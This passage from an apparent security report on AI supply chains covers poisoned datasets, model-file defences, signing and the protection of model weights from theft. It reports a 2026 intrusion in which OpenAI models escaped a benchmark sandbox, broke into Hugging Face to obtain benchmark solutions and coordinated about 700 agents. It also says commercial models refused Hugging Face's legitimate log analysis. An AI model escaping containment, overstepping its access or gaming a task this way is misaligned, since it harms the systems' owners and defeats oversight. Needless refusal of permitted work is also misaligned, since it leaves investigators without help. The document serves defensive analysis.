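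Poisoned data is even harder to trace. The online post *I poisoned a Hugging Face dataset* describes uploading a dataset with backdoored programming examples in October 2025. By the end of March 2026 it had 2,400 downloads. The writer had included an unusual username in the examples, hoping to recognise any model trained on them, but never learned whether anyone had trained one. Hugging Face removed the dataset within 48 hours of a report in April. The writer complains that nobody warned "the 2,400 people who downloaded it", but the number of people may be lower because one person can download a dataset more than once. Nothing in the post confirms that the experiment took place.

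### The July 2026 breach of Hugging Face

Hugging Face has published two reports on the most thoroughly documented attack on a model hub. *Security incident disclosure* (2026) came out on July 16, three days after the intrusion ended, when the company didn't yet know who was responsible. *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026) followed on July 27 with a detailed reconstruction. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) reprints the second report's summary.

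The attack on the hub began with a malicious dataset. Hugging Face processes the datasets on its site with software that includes a data loader, which follows settings in each dataset's configuration. The loader had two weaknesses. The first was that it followed references in HDF5, a scientific data format in which a file can refer to data stored elsewhere. The attacker used such references to read files on the loader's own machine, obtaining secret access tokens and the loader's source code. The second weakness was in how the loader filled in templates, which are texts with blanks for a program to complete. The attacker put code in a template, and the loader ran it.

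Hugging Face's first report described both weaknesses as ways to run code, but the later reconstruction found that only the template attack ran code. The difference matters to anyone checking a similar system, because blocking unknown code would have stopped only the template attack. The file reference could still have exposed the tokens.

The attacker then took control of the underlying machine and collected more credentials, which gave access to several of Hugging Face's internal clusters (groups of computers managed together). Willison (2026), commenting on the second report, mentions one stolen token for Kubernetes, the software that manages the clusters. According to the newsletter tl;dr sec, the attacker gained administrator rights on several clusters in under 13 hours and then exploited an internal service that relied on a single shared credential.

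Hugging Face recovered records of about 17,600 actions. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* breaks them down by day:

| Date | Recorded actions | Main activity |
|---|---|---|
| Thursday, July 9 | 3,779 | Getting in and setting up remote control |
| Friday, July 10 | 1,135 | Exploring the systems |
| Saturday, July 11 | 7,677 | Moving through the clusters and network |
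| Sunday, July 12 | 3,892 | Reaching the internal network and source code systems |
| Monday, July 13 | 1,130 | Taking data out, keeping access and removing traces |

The total also includes actions on a computer outside Hugging Face that the attacker used as a base. The attacker averaged one action every 22 seconds for four and a half days. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) reports that most actions failed, but the attacker could quickly try again. Hugging Face concluded that this speed makes ordinary weaknesses more damaging for defenders.

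Two thirds of the actions took place over the weekend. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious warning reaches someone within minutes on any day of the week.

#### OpenAI's models were responsible

On July 21 OpenAI announced that the attacker was a group of its own models. It had been testing them on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which AI agents find and exploit software flaws. The models escaped their isolated test environment by exploiting a previously unknown flaw in software they were allowed to use.

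Hugging Face believes that the models guessed it might host the benchmark's solutions and broke in to steal them. OpenAI's technical report likewise describes the intrusion as an unintended result of the models' attempts to solve the benchmark. An internal research model carried out most of the intrusion, and GPT-5.6 Sol also took part. Although Hugging Face's reports refer to "the agent", InfoQ's *Independent Investigation of Hugging Face Incident Reveals How Agents Collaborated and Behaved* (2026) reports that outside investigators found roughly 700 agents. They were supposed to be isolated from each other but had found a way to communicate.

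The models operated from an unsecured service belonging to a customer of Modal Labs, a cloud computing company. Modal's own systems were not compromised. OpenAI said its models had entered four accounts at four publicly available services in total.

#### How Hugging Face found out

Hugging Face detected the intrusion from a combination of signals, using a system that sorts security alerts with language models. While trying to stop the attack, the company retrieved logs from the outside base that later made it possible to reconstruct what happened.

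Hugging Face then needed help to read the logs, but commercial AI models refused to analyse the attacker's commands because their safety rules couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Forlini identifies the models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that it could run on its own computers. This also kept the stolen credentials in the logs from leaving the company.

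Forlini cites a Reuters report that OpenAI didn't realise its models were responsible until after Hugging Face's announcement on July 16, and that OpenAI employees began to see signs of the escape over the following weekend. The exact date OpenAI noticed was still unknown in late July.

#### What the models took

The only customer content the models accessed was five datasets whose names and files suggested a connection to ExploitGym or a similar benchmark. They also read some records about searches on the dataset server. Hugging Face found no tampering with public models, datasets or applications, and verified that its published packages were clean.

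The models seem to have been cautious about causing damage. Adrien Carreira, who helped write the second report, told Fortune that whenever the models sent the cloud service a destructive command, they used a setting that only simulates the result. A criminal with the same access would have had no reason to take this precaution.

The models' actions are not fully known. The reconstruction covers only those that Hugging Face could recover, and the company deciphered most, but not all, of the models' encrypted commands. Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, also warns against reading too much into the reassuring findings. For example, no unauthorised package was released, but this doesn't prove that the intruder lacked the access to release one.

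### What tampering at the hub could have meant

Attackers who publish a fake model have to persuade people to choose it. Someone who could change files across Hugging Face could instead alter models that people already trust. Users would still see the right name, the right owner and a long download history.

Storing models in safetensors would keep out malicious code but not a backdoor in the weights. Companies that had already downloaded the model would keep their clean copy until they updated it. Companies that check each file against a trusted record of its contents could detect the change.

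The more often companies download the model, the faster the damage would spread. Suppose 10,000 companies use it and the altered version stays up for 12 hours, about as long as the first bad version of Ultralytics. If each company downloads the model once every 30 days at a random time, about 167 of them would receive the altered version. If automated systems download it once a day, about 5,000 would. A backdoor might go unnoticed for months, and by then nearly all the companies would have it.

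The alteration could also reach people who had never heard of the original model if they used applications or fine-tuned models built on it. Even if Hugging Face restored the original, a backdoor could survive in the fine-tuned models, and someone would have to find and replace each one.

Hugging Face also publishes the Transformers library, and a malicious release could compromise even companies that download models only from developers they trust or store all their models on their own servers. It is therefore as important for Hugging Face to check the packages it publishes as it is to check the models.

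### Why the published cases aren't a fair sample

Victims often have good reasons to keep quiet, because an announcement can alarm customers, invite lawsuits and help other attackers. When OpenAI disclosed that its models had entered accounts at four services, it didn't name the services and said it would notify the owners directly. That may have been the right way to treat the owners, but it left outsiders with a detailed account of Hugging Face's breach and very little about the others.

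People probably discover careless attacks more often than careful ones. Users noticed the Ultralytics miner because it slowed their computers, and a programming mistake exposed the LiteLLM attack. Code that copied a few keys and deleted itself would have been much harder to notice. Published cases may therefore make attackers look less competent than they are.

Security companies, by contrast, have reasons to seek publicity. Aim Security gave Fortune the EchoLeak story before its release. *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked* (Goldman, 2025) presented it as an exclusive, with "I would be terrified" in the headline. Ravia's technical account ends by recommending Aim Security's own product as protection. Microsoft repaired the flaw, so it was real, but this kind of publicity affects which flaws become famous and how serious they sound.

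Reporting can also make a demonstration look like an attack. The headline of Fadilpašić (2026), *Hackers build zero-click attacks in Microsoft Copilot*, says that a "new ReLeak campaign looks to steal data from victims", but the "hackers" were researchers who had reported the flaws to Microsoft and knew of no victims. In *EchoLeak*, Reddy and Gujral call the attack of that name the first "real-world" exploit of its kind. The exploit targeted a real product, but readers could easily conclude that criminals had used it.

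Official severity ratings can differ for the same flaw, and they measure how bad an attack could be rather than how many people were attacked. The Hacker News' *One-Click Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Could Have Let Attackers Steal Emails* (2026) describes SearchLeak, another flaw in Copilot, which required the victim to click on a link. Microsoft labelled it critical but scored it 6.5 out of 10, which is medium on the usual scale, while the US National Vulnerability Database scored it 7.5, which is high.

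A company's interests can affect how it explains a breach. Hugging Face, whose business depends partly on open-weight models, advised other companies to keep a capable model ready on their own computers. The advice is sensible given its experience with the commercial models, but a company with a different business might have emphasised something else, such as keeping its data loader away from important credentials.

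EchoLeak, SearchLeak and ReLeak all affected Copilot. Copilot may be unusually easy to attack, or researchers may examine it more often because so many companies use it. Comparing its security with a rival's would require knowing how much effort researchers spent on each product and how many flaws they found but did not publish.

The insurer faces the same difficulty in estimating its own risk, because the same number of public reports is consistent with very different levels of risk. Suppose public reports describe ten successful attacks on email assistants in a year. If 10,000 companies use such assistants and every attack becomes public, the annual risk is 0.1%. If only one attack in 20 becomes public, the risk is 2%. If one in 20 becomes public but a million companies use the assistants, the risk is 0.02%.

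## Tests of defences for model code and files

The insurer can't learn from public reports how likely it is to download a malicious model, but it can control what happens between the download and the first use. It can choose files that hold only numbers, limit what a file can do as it loads, scan it, check who signed it, and open it on a computer with nothing worth stealing. Researchers have tested several of these defences on real malicious files. The evidence for the others is mainly announcements and official advice.

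### Files that hold only numbers

The insurer can avoid pickle's dangers by using safetensors, which stores only the weights. Kellas, Li and colleagues note in *PICKLEBALL* (2025) that the safetensors format has had independent security audits.

Running a model requires its code as well as its weights. Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues (2025) point out in *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* that weights-only formats shift the problem of trust to that code. A stranger's Python file is just as dangerous when the weights supplied with it are harmless. The 2026 flaw in Transformers came from the way the library handled a configuration file, so storing the weights in safetensors would not have prevented it.

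An attacker can also encode a program in the weights themselves, which antivirus software may not scan, according to *Artificial intelligence and machine learning*, a guide from New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre and seven partner agencies. A safetensors loader would treat the hidden program as numbers, so separate malicious code would have to extract and run it.

The ONNX format stores a model's structure as well as its weights, but normally allows only a fixed set of operations. Digregorio and colleagues consider malicious code unlikely in such a format, though it supports fewer kinds of model and is much less useful for further training.

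Safer formats have not replaced pickle. In March 2025 Kellas and colleagues examined the 16,661 Hugging Face repositories with at least 1,000 downloads a month, and 44.9% contained a pickle model. Repositories that offered only pickle had more than 400 million downloads a month. Many others offered pickle alongside a safer format, because developers who convert a model often keep the pickle version for older programs. People who fine-tune a model published in safetensors sometimes add a pickle file that records the training settings.

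### Limiting what a pickle file can call

If the insurer needs a model that exists only in pickle, it can use a loader that refuses most function calls. PyTorch's weights-only loader permits a short, fixed list of functions and has been the default since version 2.6. Kellas and colleagues checked 1,426 popular pickle-only repositories and found that 219 (15%) had at least one model that needed something outside the list. Some libraries, such as the text-processing library flair, turn the protection off so that their models will load.

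PickleBall, the system that Kellas and colleagues built, writes a separate list for each library. It relies on the fact that a harmless file needs only the functions that rebuild the model, and the library's source code shows what a model is made of. PickleBall works out the list as follows:

1. It starts with the class (the type of object) that the library's loading function is supposed to return.
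2. If the class has its own function for rebuilding saved objects, PickleBall permits that function and looks up the types of data it uses.
3. Otherwise, PickleBall permits the class itself and looks up its variants and the types of all its parts.
4. It repeats this for every new type it finds, until there are none left.

The result is two lists, one of things a file may mention and a shorter one of functions it may call. When a file mentions something that isn't on the first list, the loader inserts an inactive placeholder and raises an error only if the program later tries to use it. Harmless models can therefore load even if they contain leftovers from training, such as a record of the settings, that aren't needed to run them.

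Kellas and colleagues tested PickleBall on 84 malicious files and on 252 harmless models from 16 libraries. It blocked every malicious file and loaded 201 of the harmless models (79.8%), which gave their usual outputs. PyTorch's loader also blocked every malicious file but loaded only 157 harmless models (62.3%). PickleBall typically took 14 seconds to write a list, and using the list added an average of 2.6% to loading time.

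PickleBall wrongly rejected 51 harmless models, 44 of which came from two libraries in the YOLO family, which recognise objects in images. Some of these models refer to a component by a shorter name than the library does, so the name in the file didn't match the one on PickleBall's list.

PickleBall's perfect score on malicious files is less conclusive, because nobody had designed any of the 84 files to defeat it. Earlier searches of Hugging Face had found 82 of them, and the researchers made the other two to evade scanners. PickleBall's lists usually permitted 61 functions, although most of the harmless models called only two to four. An attacker might be able to do harm by combining permitted functions, though Kellas and colleagues know of no such attack. They also assume that the library itself is not malicious, and they had to edit the source code of five of the 16 libraries before PickleBall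 could analyse it.

### Scanners

A scanner looks for signs of malicious code and warns the user, usually before anyone loads the file. Most scanners search for functions that attackers are known to use. ModelTracer, which Casey and colleagues used in their survey, instead loads the model and monitors what it does.

Kellas and colleagues ran two scanners on their 336 files. Pradhan, Nambiar and Soremekun (2026), in *ShadowPickle*, ran a harder test with 3,000 malicious files that they had designed to escape detection, along with 3,000 harmless ones. The table shows how many files each tool flagged or refused to load:

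| Tool | Malicious files, Kellas and colleagues | Harmless files, Kellas and colleagues | Malicious files, Pradhan and colleagues | Harmless files, Pradhan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | 89% | 6% | 0% | 0% |
| PickleScan | Not tested | Not tested | 0% | 0% |
| Fickling | Not tested | Not tested | 100% | 94% |
| ModelTracer | 52% | 0% | 89% | 0% |
| PyTorch's weights-only loader | 100% | 38% | 68% | 2% |
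| PickleBall | 100% | 20% | Not tested | Not tested |

ModelScan did much better than ModelTracer in one test and much worse in the other, so neither test provides a general ranking of the tools. Fickling caught every malicious file in the second test only because it flagged nearly every file.

The results for PyTorch's loader also depend on the sample. It rejected 38% of the harmless models in the first test, where the researchers deliberately chose libraries with their own types of model, but only 2% of the popular text-generation models in the second. The malicious files it missed were all of one kind, and it stopped only 39 in 1,000 of those. Every attack in the second test required the victim to install or download something besides the model, so the percentages would overstate the risk to a company that forbids this.

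Pradhan and colleagues left PickleBall out of their tests because someone has to specify the library and type of model in each case. PickleBall therefore remains untested against the kind of attack that beat PyTorch's loader, and its lists for PyTorch models include that loader's list.

In *The Art of Hide and Seek*, Liu, Meng and colleagues (2025) submitted 133 test cases to four commercial scanners, including two that Hugging Face runs on uploaded models. The best scanner missed 89% of the cases, and the others missed nearly all. The researchers also identified 22 routes by which common libraries can end up loading pickle data, 19 of which none of the scanners covered.

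These rates apply to the versions tested. Protect AI updated its online scanner after Liu and colleagues reported some of their findings, and Keras blocked one of the attack routes. NVIDIA postponed a decision on another route for a year because its developers couldn't fix the problem without making the program unusable.

Even a scanner that works well can raise mostly false alarms when few models are malicious. Suppose 10 of every 10,000 models are malicious, close to the share that Casey and colleagues found, and a scanner performs as ModelScan did in the first test. It would flag about 9 malicious models and 634 harmless ones. About 70 in 71 warnings would be false, and an employee who investigated every one might soon stop.

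ModelTracer missed 40 of the 84 malicious files that Kellas and colleagues tested it on, so its count of 14 malicious files on Hugging Face may be too low.

### Settings and labels that promise safety

Keras has a setting called "safe mode", which is supposed to stop a model file from running arbitrary code. Skops, a library for saving models made with the toolkit scikit-learn, is advertised as providing "secure persistence". Keras and Skops both describe the model in JSON instead of pickle.

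Digregorio and colleagues found six previously unknown flaws, three each in Keras and Skops, that let a model file run an attacker's code. Both libraries use JSON, which can't run anything by itself, as a set of instructions for building Python objects. If the library doesn't check the instructions strictly enough, the file can make it build or call something dangerous. Two of the flaws were simpler. Keras silently ignored the safe setting when a user opened a file in an older format, and a Skops tool for writing model descriptions silently switched to an unsafe loader if the file wasn't in the expected format.

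The developers have fixed all six, and users need at least Keras 3.11.3 and Skops 0.13.0 to have every fix. Google's security team told the researchers that it no longer regarded safe mode as a security boundary. "Loading untrusted models is like running untrusted code", it wrote. The Keras developers repaired safe mode anyway.

Several weeks after the flaws became public, the researchers uploaded a working example of each to Hugging Face, with the company's permission. Of the six files, Hugging Face labelled three "Unsafe" and two "Safe", and left one unlabelled because one scanner didn't finish. Both "Safe" files were in Skops, a format that Hugging Face had introduced but none of the scanners supported. Hugging Face also labelled two harmless Keras models "Unsafe".

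Users seem to take such words at face value. Digregorio and colleagues surveyed 53 people who had experience of sharing or loading models, and asked how comfortable they would be running short pieces of code that loaded a shared model:

| Setting | Average comfort, out of 10 | People worried about malicious code |
|---|---|---|
| Keras, safe mode off | 4.5 | 44 |
| Keras, safe mode on | 7.8 | 8 |
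| PyTorch, weights-only off | 5.9 | 28 |
| PyTorch, weights-only on | 7.0 | 13 |

The Keras setting reassured people more, although it had the newly discovered flaws. Its name may explain part of the difference, but the survey also told people that with the PyTorch option they would have to get the model's code separately, which could have worried them. Thirty-nine of the 53 said they would feel more comfortable if the model came from a hub such as Hugging Face. The researchers recruited people through social media and professional contacts and describe the results as indicative only.

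### Signing a model

Scanners and loaders examine what a file contains. A signature lets the insurer check who published the file and whether anyone has changed it since. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, describe a common format for this from the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group. It relies on hashes. A hash is a short code calculated from a file's contents, and in practice nobody can make a different file with the same hash. Signing and checking a model works like this:

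1. The developer's program calculates a hash for every file in the model, including the weights, the configuration and any code.
2. It puts the file names and hashes in a list, called a manifest.
3. It signs the manifest with a secret key and publishes the signature alongside the model.
4. Before loading the model, the insurer's program checks that the signature is valid and belongs to the expected developer.
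5. It recalculates the hashes of the downloaded files and compares them with the manifest. If any differ, it refuses to load the model.

The fourth step has to include the developer's identity, because an attacker can publish a fake model with their own valid signature. IBM, which signs some of its Granite models, tells users to check that the signature came from a particular IBM account.

Suppose an intruder at the hub replaces the model that the insurer uses with a backdoored copy. The insurer's program rejects the copy because its hash is different and the intruder can't sign a new manifest without the developer's key. Now suppose the attacker had instead poisoned the training data months earlier, and the developer trained and signed the model without noticing the backdoor. Every hash matches and the signature is genuine, but the assistant still forwards the finance department's mail when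 the trigger appears. The signature proves only that the model came from the developer and hasn't changed since it was signed.

The timing of the signature therefore matters. Google (2025) recommends signing during training and checking the signature when someone uploads the model, builds it into an application or trains it further. Google's guarantee holds only if nobody has compromised the training computers. NVIDIA signs models just before it publishes them in its NGC catalogue, so a model tampered with between training and publication would still receive a valid signature.

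Signing has spread among some large companies, but the evidence doesn't show how many people check the signatures. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* announced version 1.0 of a tool that signs and verifies models with a single command. OpenSSF reports that NVIDIA's catalogue uses its signing format and that it built a prototype for Kaggle, Google's model hub. Nguyen and colleagues examined code that loads flagged models, and their findings suggest that few programs check a model's origin or integrity.

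### Copies that the signature doesn't cover

Many people who run a model on their own computers use a quantized copy instead of the files that the developer signed. In a quantized copy, the weights are rounded to fewer digits so that the model needs less memory. Someone other than the developer usually makes this copy. Liu and Tsai (2026) point out in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* that the developer's signature can't be used to verify the new file. The person who made it can sign it, but could do so just as easily after adding a backdoor.

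Other people can check a converted model file independently if they can repeat the conversion and get exactly the same file. Programmers call this a reproducible build, and more than 96% of the packages for one version of the Debian operating system passed such a test. Liu and Tsai looked at 198 of the most downloaded repositories of quantized models on Hugging Face in August 2026, and none recorded everything needed to repeat the conversion. The file format, GGUF, has no place to record which compiler and settings the converter used, and the written descriptions didn't supply the missing information.

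Liu and Tsai tried to reproduce eight model files from four repositories that published more information than most. They couldn't reproduce any of the files in the most common 4-bit format from the published details alone. After they worked out the missing compiler setting and, for some models, how much each part had been rounded, they reproduced seven of the eight exactly on one common type of processor and five on another.

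Better records could therefore make many of these copies verifiable. One compiler setting produced identical files on every system that Liu and Tsai tested and barely affected the model's quality. An approximate match is a poor substitute, because their statistical test failed to detect a small, targeted change to the weights. Even an exact match shows only that the conversion was honest, and a faithful conversion could carry over a backdoor from the original model.

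### Inventories

After someone discovers a flaw in a library or a popular base model, a company needs to know which of its systems use it. A software bill of materials lists a program's components, and an AI bill of materials adds the models and datasets, ideally with their versions, sources and licences. Such a list can save days of searching after an attack, but it doesn't prevent the attack.

An AI bill of materials can be only as complete and accurate as the information that developers publish. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (2026) describes an earlier evaluation, ALOHA, which attempted to produce these inventories for 312 models and encountered incomplete and inconsistent descriptions. Most of the flagged models in Nguyen and colleagues' survey named no parent model, although some may not have had one.

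An inventory can also be wrong. *TAIBOM* (2025) says the trust guarantees in existing formats are limited and often impossible to verify, and proposes attaching cryptographic evidence to each entry. AIBoMGen creates and signs the inventory automatically while the model is training, which reduces the chance of later mistakes or made-up entries. Neither method would reveal copied code, such as the code that gave rival model servers the same flaw.

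### Pinned versions and isolated loading

Programs that ask a hub for a model by name usually get the latest version. The insurer can instead pin the model by specifying one exact version. In the earlier example of a model altered at the hub for 12 hours, a company that had pinned an older version would normally have avoided the altered copy. If the company also keeps its own record of the file's hash, it doesn't have to trust the hub to return the right file. This also prevents an attacker from substituting an older release that has a valid signature and a known flaw.

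Pinning a version also stops fixes from arriving automatically. A company that had pinned a vulnerable version of Transformers would have stayed exposed after Hugging Face released the fix, so someone has to test and approve updates regularly.

Isolation limits the damage if other defences fail. The insurer can open a new model on a separate machine that has no passwords, company files or internet connection. Malicious code may still run there, but there is little to steal and no way to send it out. If the model is in pickle format, the insurer can save the weights as safetensors on that machine and move only the new file to its main systems.

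Isolation depends on the software that enforces it, and that software can fail. OpenAI's models escaped their test environment before breaking into Hugging Face, and Copilot's sandbox failed to block outgoing traffic. Isolation also seems to be uncommon where it would help most, since none of the five hubs that Siddiq and colleagues studied ran custom model code in isolation. Digregorio and colleagues report that Kaggle relies partly on the isolation of its online notebooks, but this doesn't protect someone who downloads a model and runs it elsewhere.

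### Official guidance

The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) first published the guide mentioned earlier on October 16, 2025. An expanded version followed in March 2026, backed by agencies from Canada, Japan, New Zealand, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US. The US agency is the National Security Agency (NSA), part of the Defense Department. NSA's *Cybersecurity Advisories & Guidance* dates its copy March 13. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2026) lists the changes, which include new advice to quarantine outside data and to test whether models perform as expected.

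The guide recommends nearly every defence described above, including using formats without executable code, checking hashes and signatures, requiring inventories from suppliers, and keeping a register of approved model versions. It warns that checking data against its source can't reveal changes made before publication, and the same applies to models. It also suggests scanners, but says "their effectiveness can be hard to verify", which fits the test results.

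Some of the guide's advice is hard to follow or may not work. The guide says that secure formats and weights-only loading rarely have significant downsides, but the weights-only loader couldn't fully handle 15% of the popular pickle-only repositories. It also recommends reproducible builds, but Liu and Tsai's results suggest that most users of quantized models can't achieve them. It says that fine-tuning or pruning a model (removing some of its weights) can help against poisoning, but *Sleeper Agents* found that further training can leave a backdoor intact.

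The guide isn't binding, and it leaves each organisation to decide which measures matter most. *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512*, part of the annual US defence law, requires the Defense Department to develop and implement a security policy for its AI systems within 180 days of the law's enactment. The policy must address malicious code in model files, tampering with models, prompt injection and supply chain attacks.

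For the insurer, the cheapest combination is probably to use safetensors from a known developer, pin the version, check the signature where there is one, and load the model in isolation the first time. None of this prevents prompt injection, which reaches the model after it is running. The table shows which of the other routes each defence blocks:

| Defence | Malicious code in the model file | Malicious code in accompanying files or packages | Model replaced or altered after release | Backdoor in the developer's original weights |
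|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number-only format | Yes | No | No | No |
| Restricted loading | Mostly | No | No | No |
| Code scanner | Some known attacks | Some known attacks | Only if the change adds code it recognises | No |
| Signature check | Only if an attacker adds it after signing | Only for signed files, and only after signing | Yes, if the signing key is safe | No |
| Repeating the conversion | Only code added during conversion | No | Yes, for quantized copies | No |
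| Inventory | No, but helps to find affected systems | No, but helps to find affected systems | No | No, but helps to find affected systems |
| Pinned version with a recorded hash | Only later additions | Only for pinned files, and only later additions | Yes, after the first download | No |
| Isolated loading | Limits the damage | Limits the damage | No | No |

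## Assessments of how well model weights are protected from theft

If the insurer uses a provider's interface instead of downloading a model, it never handles the weights, so it doesn't have to check them for malicious code. But it depends on the developer to keep anyone else from copying the weights.

A thief who stole a model's weights could use the model for little more than the cost of running it. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) cites estimates that training cost $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, while generating a thousand tokens cost less than half a cent. The thief would also need to know the model's architecture, but might be able to work it out from the weights.

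Like anyone who downloads an open-weight model, the thief could run the stolen model without the provider's safeguards, retrain it or search it privately for weaknesses. Private search is the greatest threat to the insurer, because the thief could perfect an email on the stolen copy and then send it to companies that use the original. A stolen copy could also make attacks much cheaper to develop, which would weaken the protection that comes from having many models on the market. If the developer discovered the theft and released a retrained model, some of the thief's attacks might still work on it.

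An intruder who can copy weights may also be able to alter them and plant a backdoor. A cryptographic signature would expose the alteration but wouldn't prevent the copying.

### How RAND produced its Security Levels

Outsiders can hardly test whether a developer could keep out a foreign intelligence agency, so RAND relied largely on expert opinion. Its researchers interviewed 32 people (the report's conclusion says 31), including 14 senior staff at leading AI companies and six government security specialists. They then built the levels in four steps:

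1. They divided attackers into five groups by skill and resources, from amateurs to the best-funded government operations.
2. They listed the routes by which an attacker could get at weights. A route qualified if they found evidence of its use in a real attack, if most of the experts who commented thought it likely to emerge, or if several experts said that it had happened in secret.
3. They asked the experts to score each route from 1 to 5, according to how likely a single operation by each group was to succeed with it against an average technology company.
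4. They assigned each protection to the lowest level at which attackers could feasibly use the route it blocks, and revised the results with the experts.

The second step produced 38 routes in nine categories, including unpatched software, stolen passwords, forgotten copies of the weights, wiretaps, bribery and a military takeover. Some are cheap; RAND mentions a $180 USB cable that gives an attacker full remote control of a device.

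The table shows which attackers each level should stop and how many independent layers of security RAND recommends:

| Level | Attackers | Independent layers |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and experienced hackers who attack at random | Not specified |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attempts with moderate effort | Not specified |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, terrorist groups and disgruntled employees | 2 |
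| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading intelligence agencies and state-backed groups | 4 |
| SL5 | Most of the few operations to which the most capable governments give top priority | 8 |

By RAND's definitions, a system at any of the first four security levels can "likely" stop the attackers listed for that level, but at SL5 a developer could only "plausibly" claim that its system does so. In 2024, RAND considered SL5 impossible to achieve with existing technology.

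The levels are informed judgements, and the experts were least sure about the most dangerous attackers. Most of them commented on only a minority of the routes, and RAND describes the published scores as a rough centre of opinion rather than an average. The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2. They disagreed more about the higher levels, where some thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker and others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable governments. RAND warns that its scores may be too low, because the public learns of only some attacks.

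A strong defence against one route of theft doesn't make up for a weak defence against another. If a developer keeps its weights behind several layers of security but an engineer leaves a copy on a test server, a thief can take that copy without getting through those layers.

### Fewer people and narrower access

The developer has to know where every copy of the weights is. RAND recommends keeping the weights on a small number of monitored systems at SL2 and above, and at SL3 it adds strict limits on who can access them.

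The number of people who can copy the weights matters because an attacker needs only one of them. Suppose each has an independent 0.1% chance each year of accepting a bribe, giving in to a threat or losing control of their account. With 1,000 people, the chance that at least one does so is 63%. With 30 people, it is 3%. If two people have to approve every copy, the attacker needs two of the 30, and the chance falls to about 0.04%. In reality the risks aren't independent, since a spy agency that has recruited one employee can use that person to identify another.

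RAND's experts disagreed strongly about how far developers should limit access to model weights. Some insisted that weights can't be secure unless the developer cuts the number of people who can access them to the low tens. Others thought such a cut unnecessary or unworkable.

A hardened interface makes it easier to protect a model's weights while letting researchers use them. Researchers often need to query a model, fine-tune it or measure its internal activity, but they rarely need the whole weights file. At SL3, they work through a program that performs those tasks and offers no simple way to copy the weights. The program has to be small because every extra feature might contain a flaw that lets someone bypass it. At SL4, RAND calls for specialised hardware instead of software wherever the weight system connects to anything outside.

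Developers also watch their own staff. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) summarises a Financial Times investigation which found that OpenAI had hired from the CIA and closed off parts of its offices with turnstiles and tented areas. Anthropic had recruited from US intelligence agencies to monitor risks among its employees. At Meta, even senior vice-presidents needed permission to enter the building that houses its Superintelligence Lab. In a securities filing, Anthropic said that people using false identities had applied for jobs there and that it expected more such applications. These details show that the companies take spying seriously, but they do not show how often a spy would get past the companies' defences.

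### Limits on outgoing data

Weights are large, so a developer can slow their theft even if every other defence fails. For SL4 and above, RAND recommends that hardware limit how fast data can leave the system that stores the weights. An intruder who controls the software still can't exceed the limit.

One terabyte is 8 trillion bits. At 100 megabits a second, it takes 80,000 seconds to send, or about 22 hours. At 1 megabit a second it takes 93 days. But a thief can compress the weights first, for example by rounding each number from 16 bits to four, as people do when they make quantized copies. The copy is somewhat worse but a quarter of the size:

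| Limit on outgoing data | One terabyte | After fourfold compression |
|---|---|---|
| 100 megabits a second | 22 hours | 5.6 hours |
| 1 megabit a second | 93 days | 23 days |
| 0.1 megabits a second | 2.5 years | 7.6 months |

A limit only delays the theft, so the developer has to notice it in time. RAND notes that most intrusions by advanced, persistent attackers go undiscovered for years. Even 93 days may be too short to detect such an attacker.

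The limit also has to be high enough for the model to serve its users. At about four bytes per token, 1 megabit a second carries about 31,000 tokens of plain text a second, enough for about 600 people at once if each receives 50 tokens a second. A popular service needs far more, so its developer has to raise the limit or run the model at many sites, each with a full copy of the weights. An attacker who controlled ten sites could take a different tenth of the file from each, and the theft would take about nine days instead of 93.

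This may help explain why rate limits caused a heated debate among RAND's experts. Some thought the limits were extremely useful and caused little inconvenience, while others thought they were ineffective and very harmful to legitimate use. Rate limits can protect a model used by a few hundred researchers much more easily than one that answers millions of customers.

### Confidential computing

A developer can encrypt weights while they are stored on a disk or sent between machines, but an ordinary chip has to decrypt them to run the model. Anyone who controls the machine might then read them from its memory. Confidential computing keeps the decrypted weights inside a protected part of the hardware. The chip also produces an attestation, a signed statement identifying the chip and the code it is running. The developer's key server checks the attestation and sends the decryption key only if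 the chip and the code are on its approved list.

RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that this was the right next step, although in mid-2024 the technology wasn't ready for everyday use.

In October 2025 researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and elsewhere published an attack called TEE.fail. They built a device for less than $1,000, attached it to the connection between a server's processor and its memory, and recorded the encrypted traffic. The Intel and AMD processors they tested always encrypted a given value at a given address the same way. This let the researchers recognise repeated values and work out secret keys, including keys used to sign attestations. Someone with such a key can forge attestations, and the researchers used forged ones to undermine the protection on NVIDIA's graphics processors. Another attack from the same month, Battering RAM, used a $50 device against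 an older type of memory.

Intel and AMD replied that their products don't protect against physical attacks of this kind, and AMD said it planned no fix for TEE.fail. NVIDIA said physical security measures reduce the risk.

Those replies are reasonable for a developer that runs its models in its own guarded building. They are less reassuring if the developer sends its weights to someone else's data centre, where the operator's staff can open the servers. A forged attestation could cause the key server to send the decryption key to an unprotected machine.

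In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a draft standard for the top of RAND's scale, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) describe other gaps. Memory protection on NVIDIA's Blackwell chips depends on the server's main processor, so an attacker who compromises that processor may also defeat the memory protection. They also warn that a thief could combine several approved operations to leak data, which current chips cannot prevent. They want AI chips that control access to their own memory and resist physical tampering, but such features take years to develop.

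### Physical isolation and the SL5 standard

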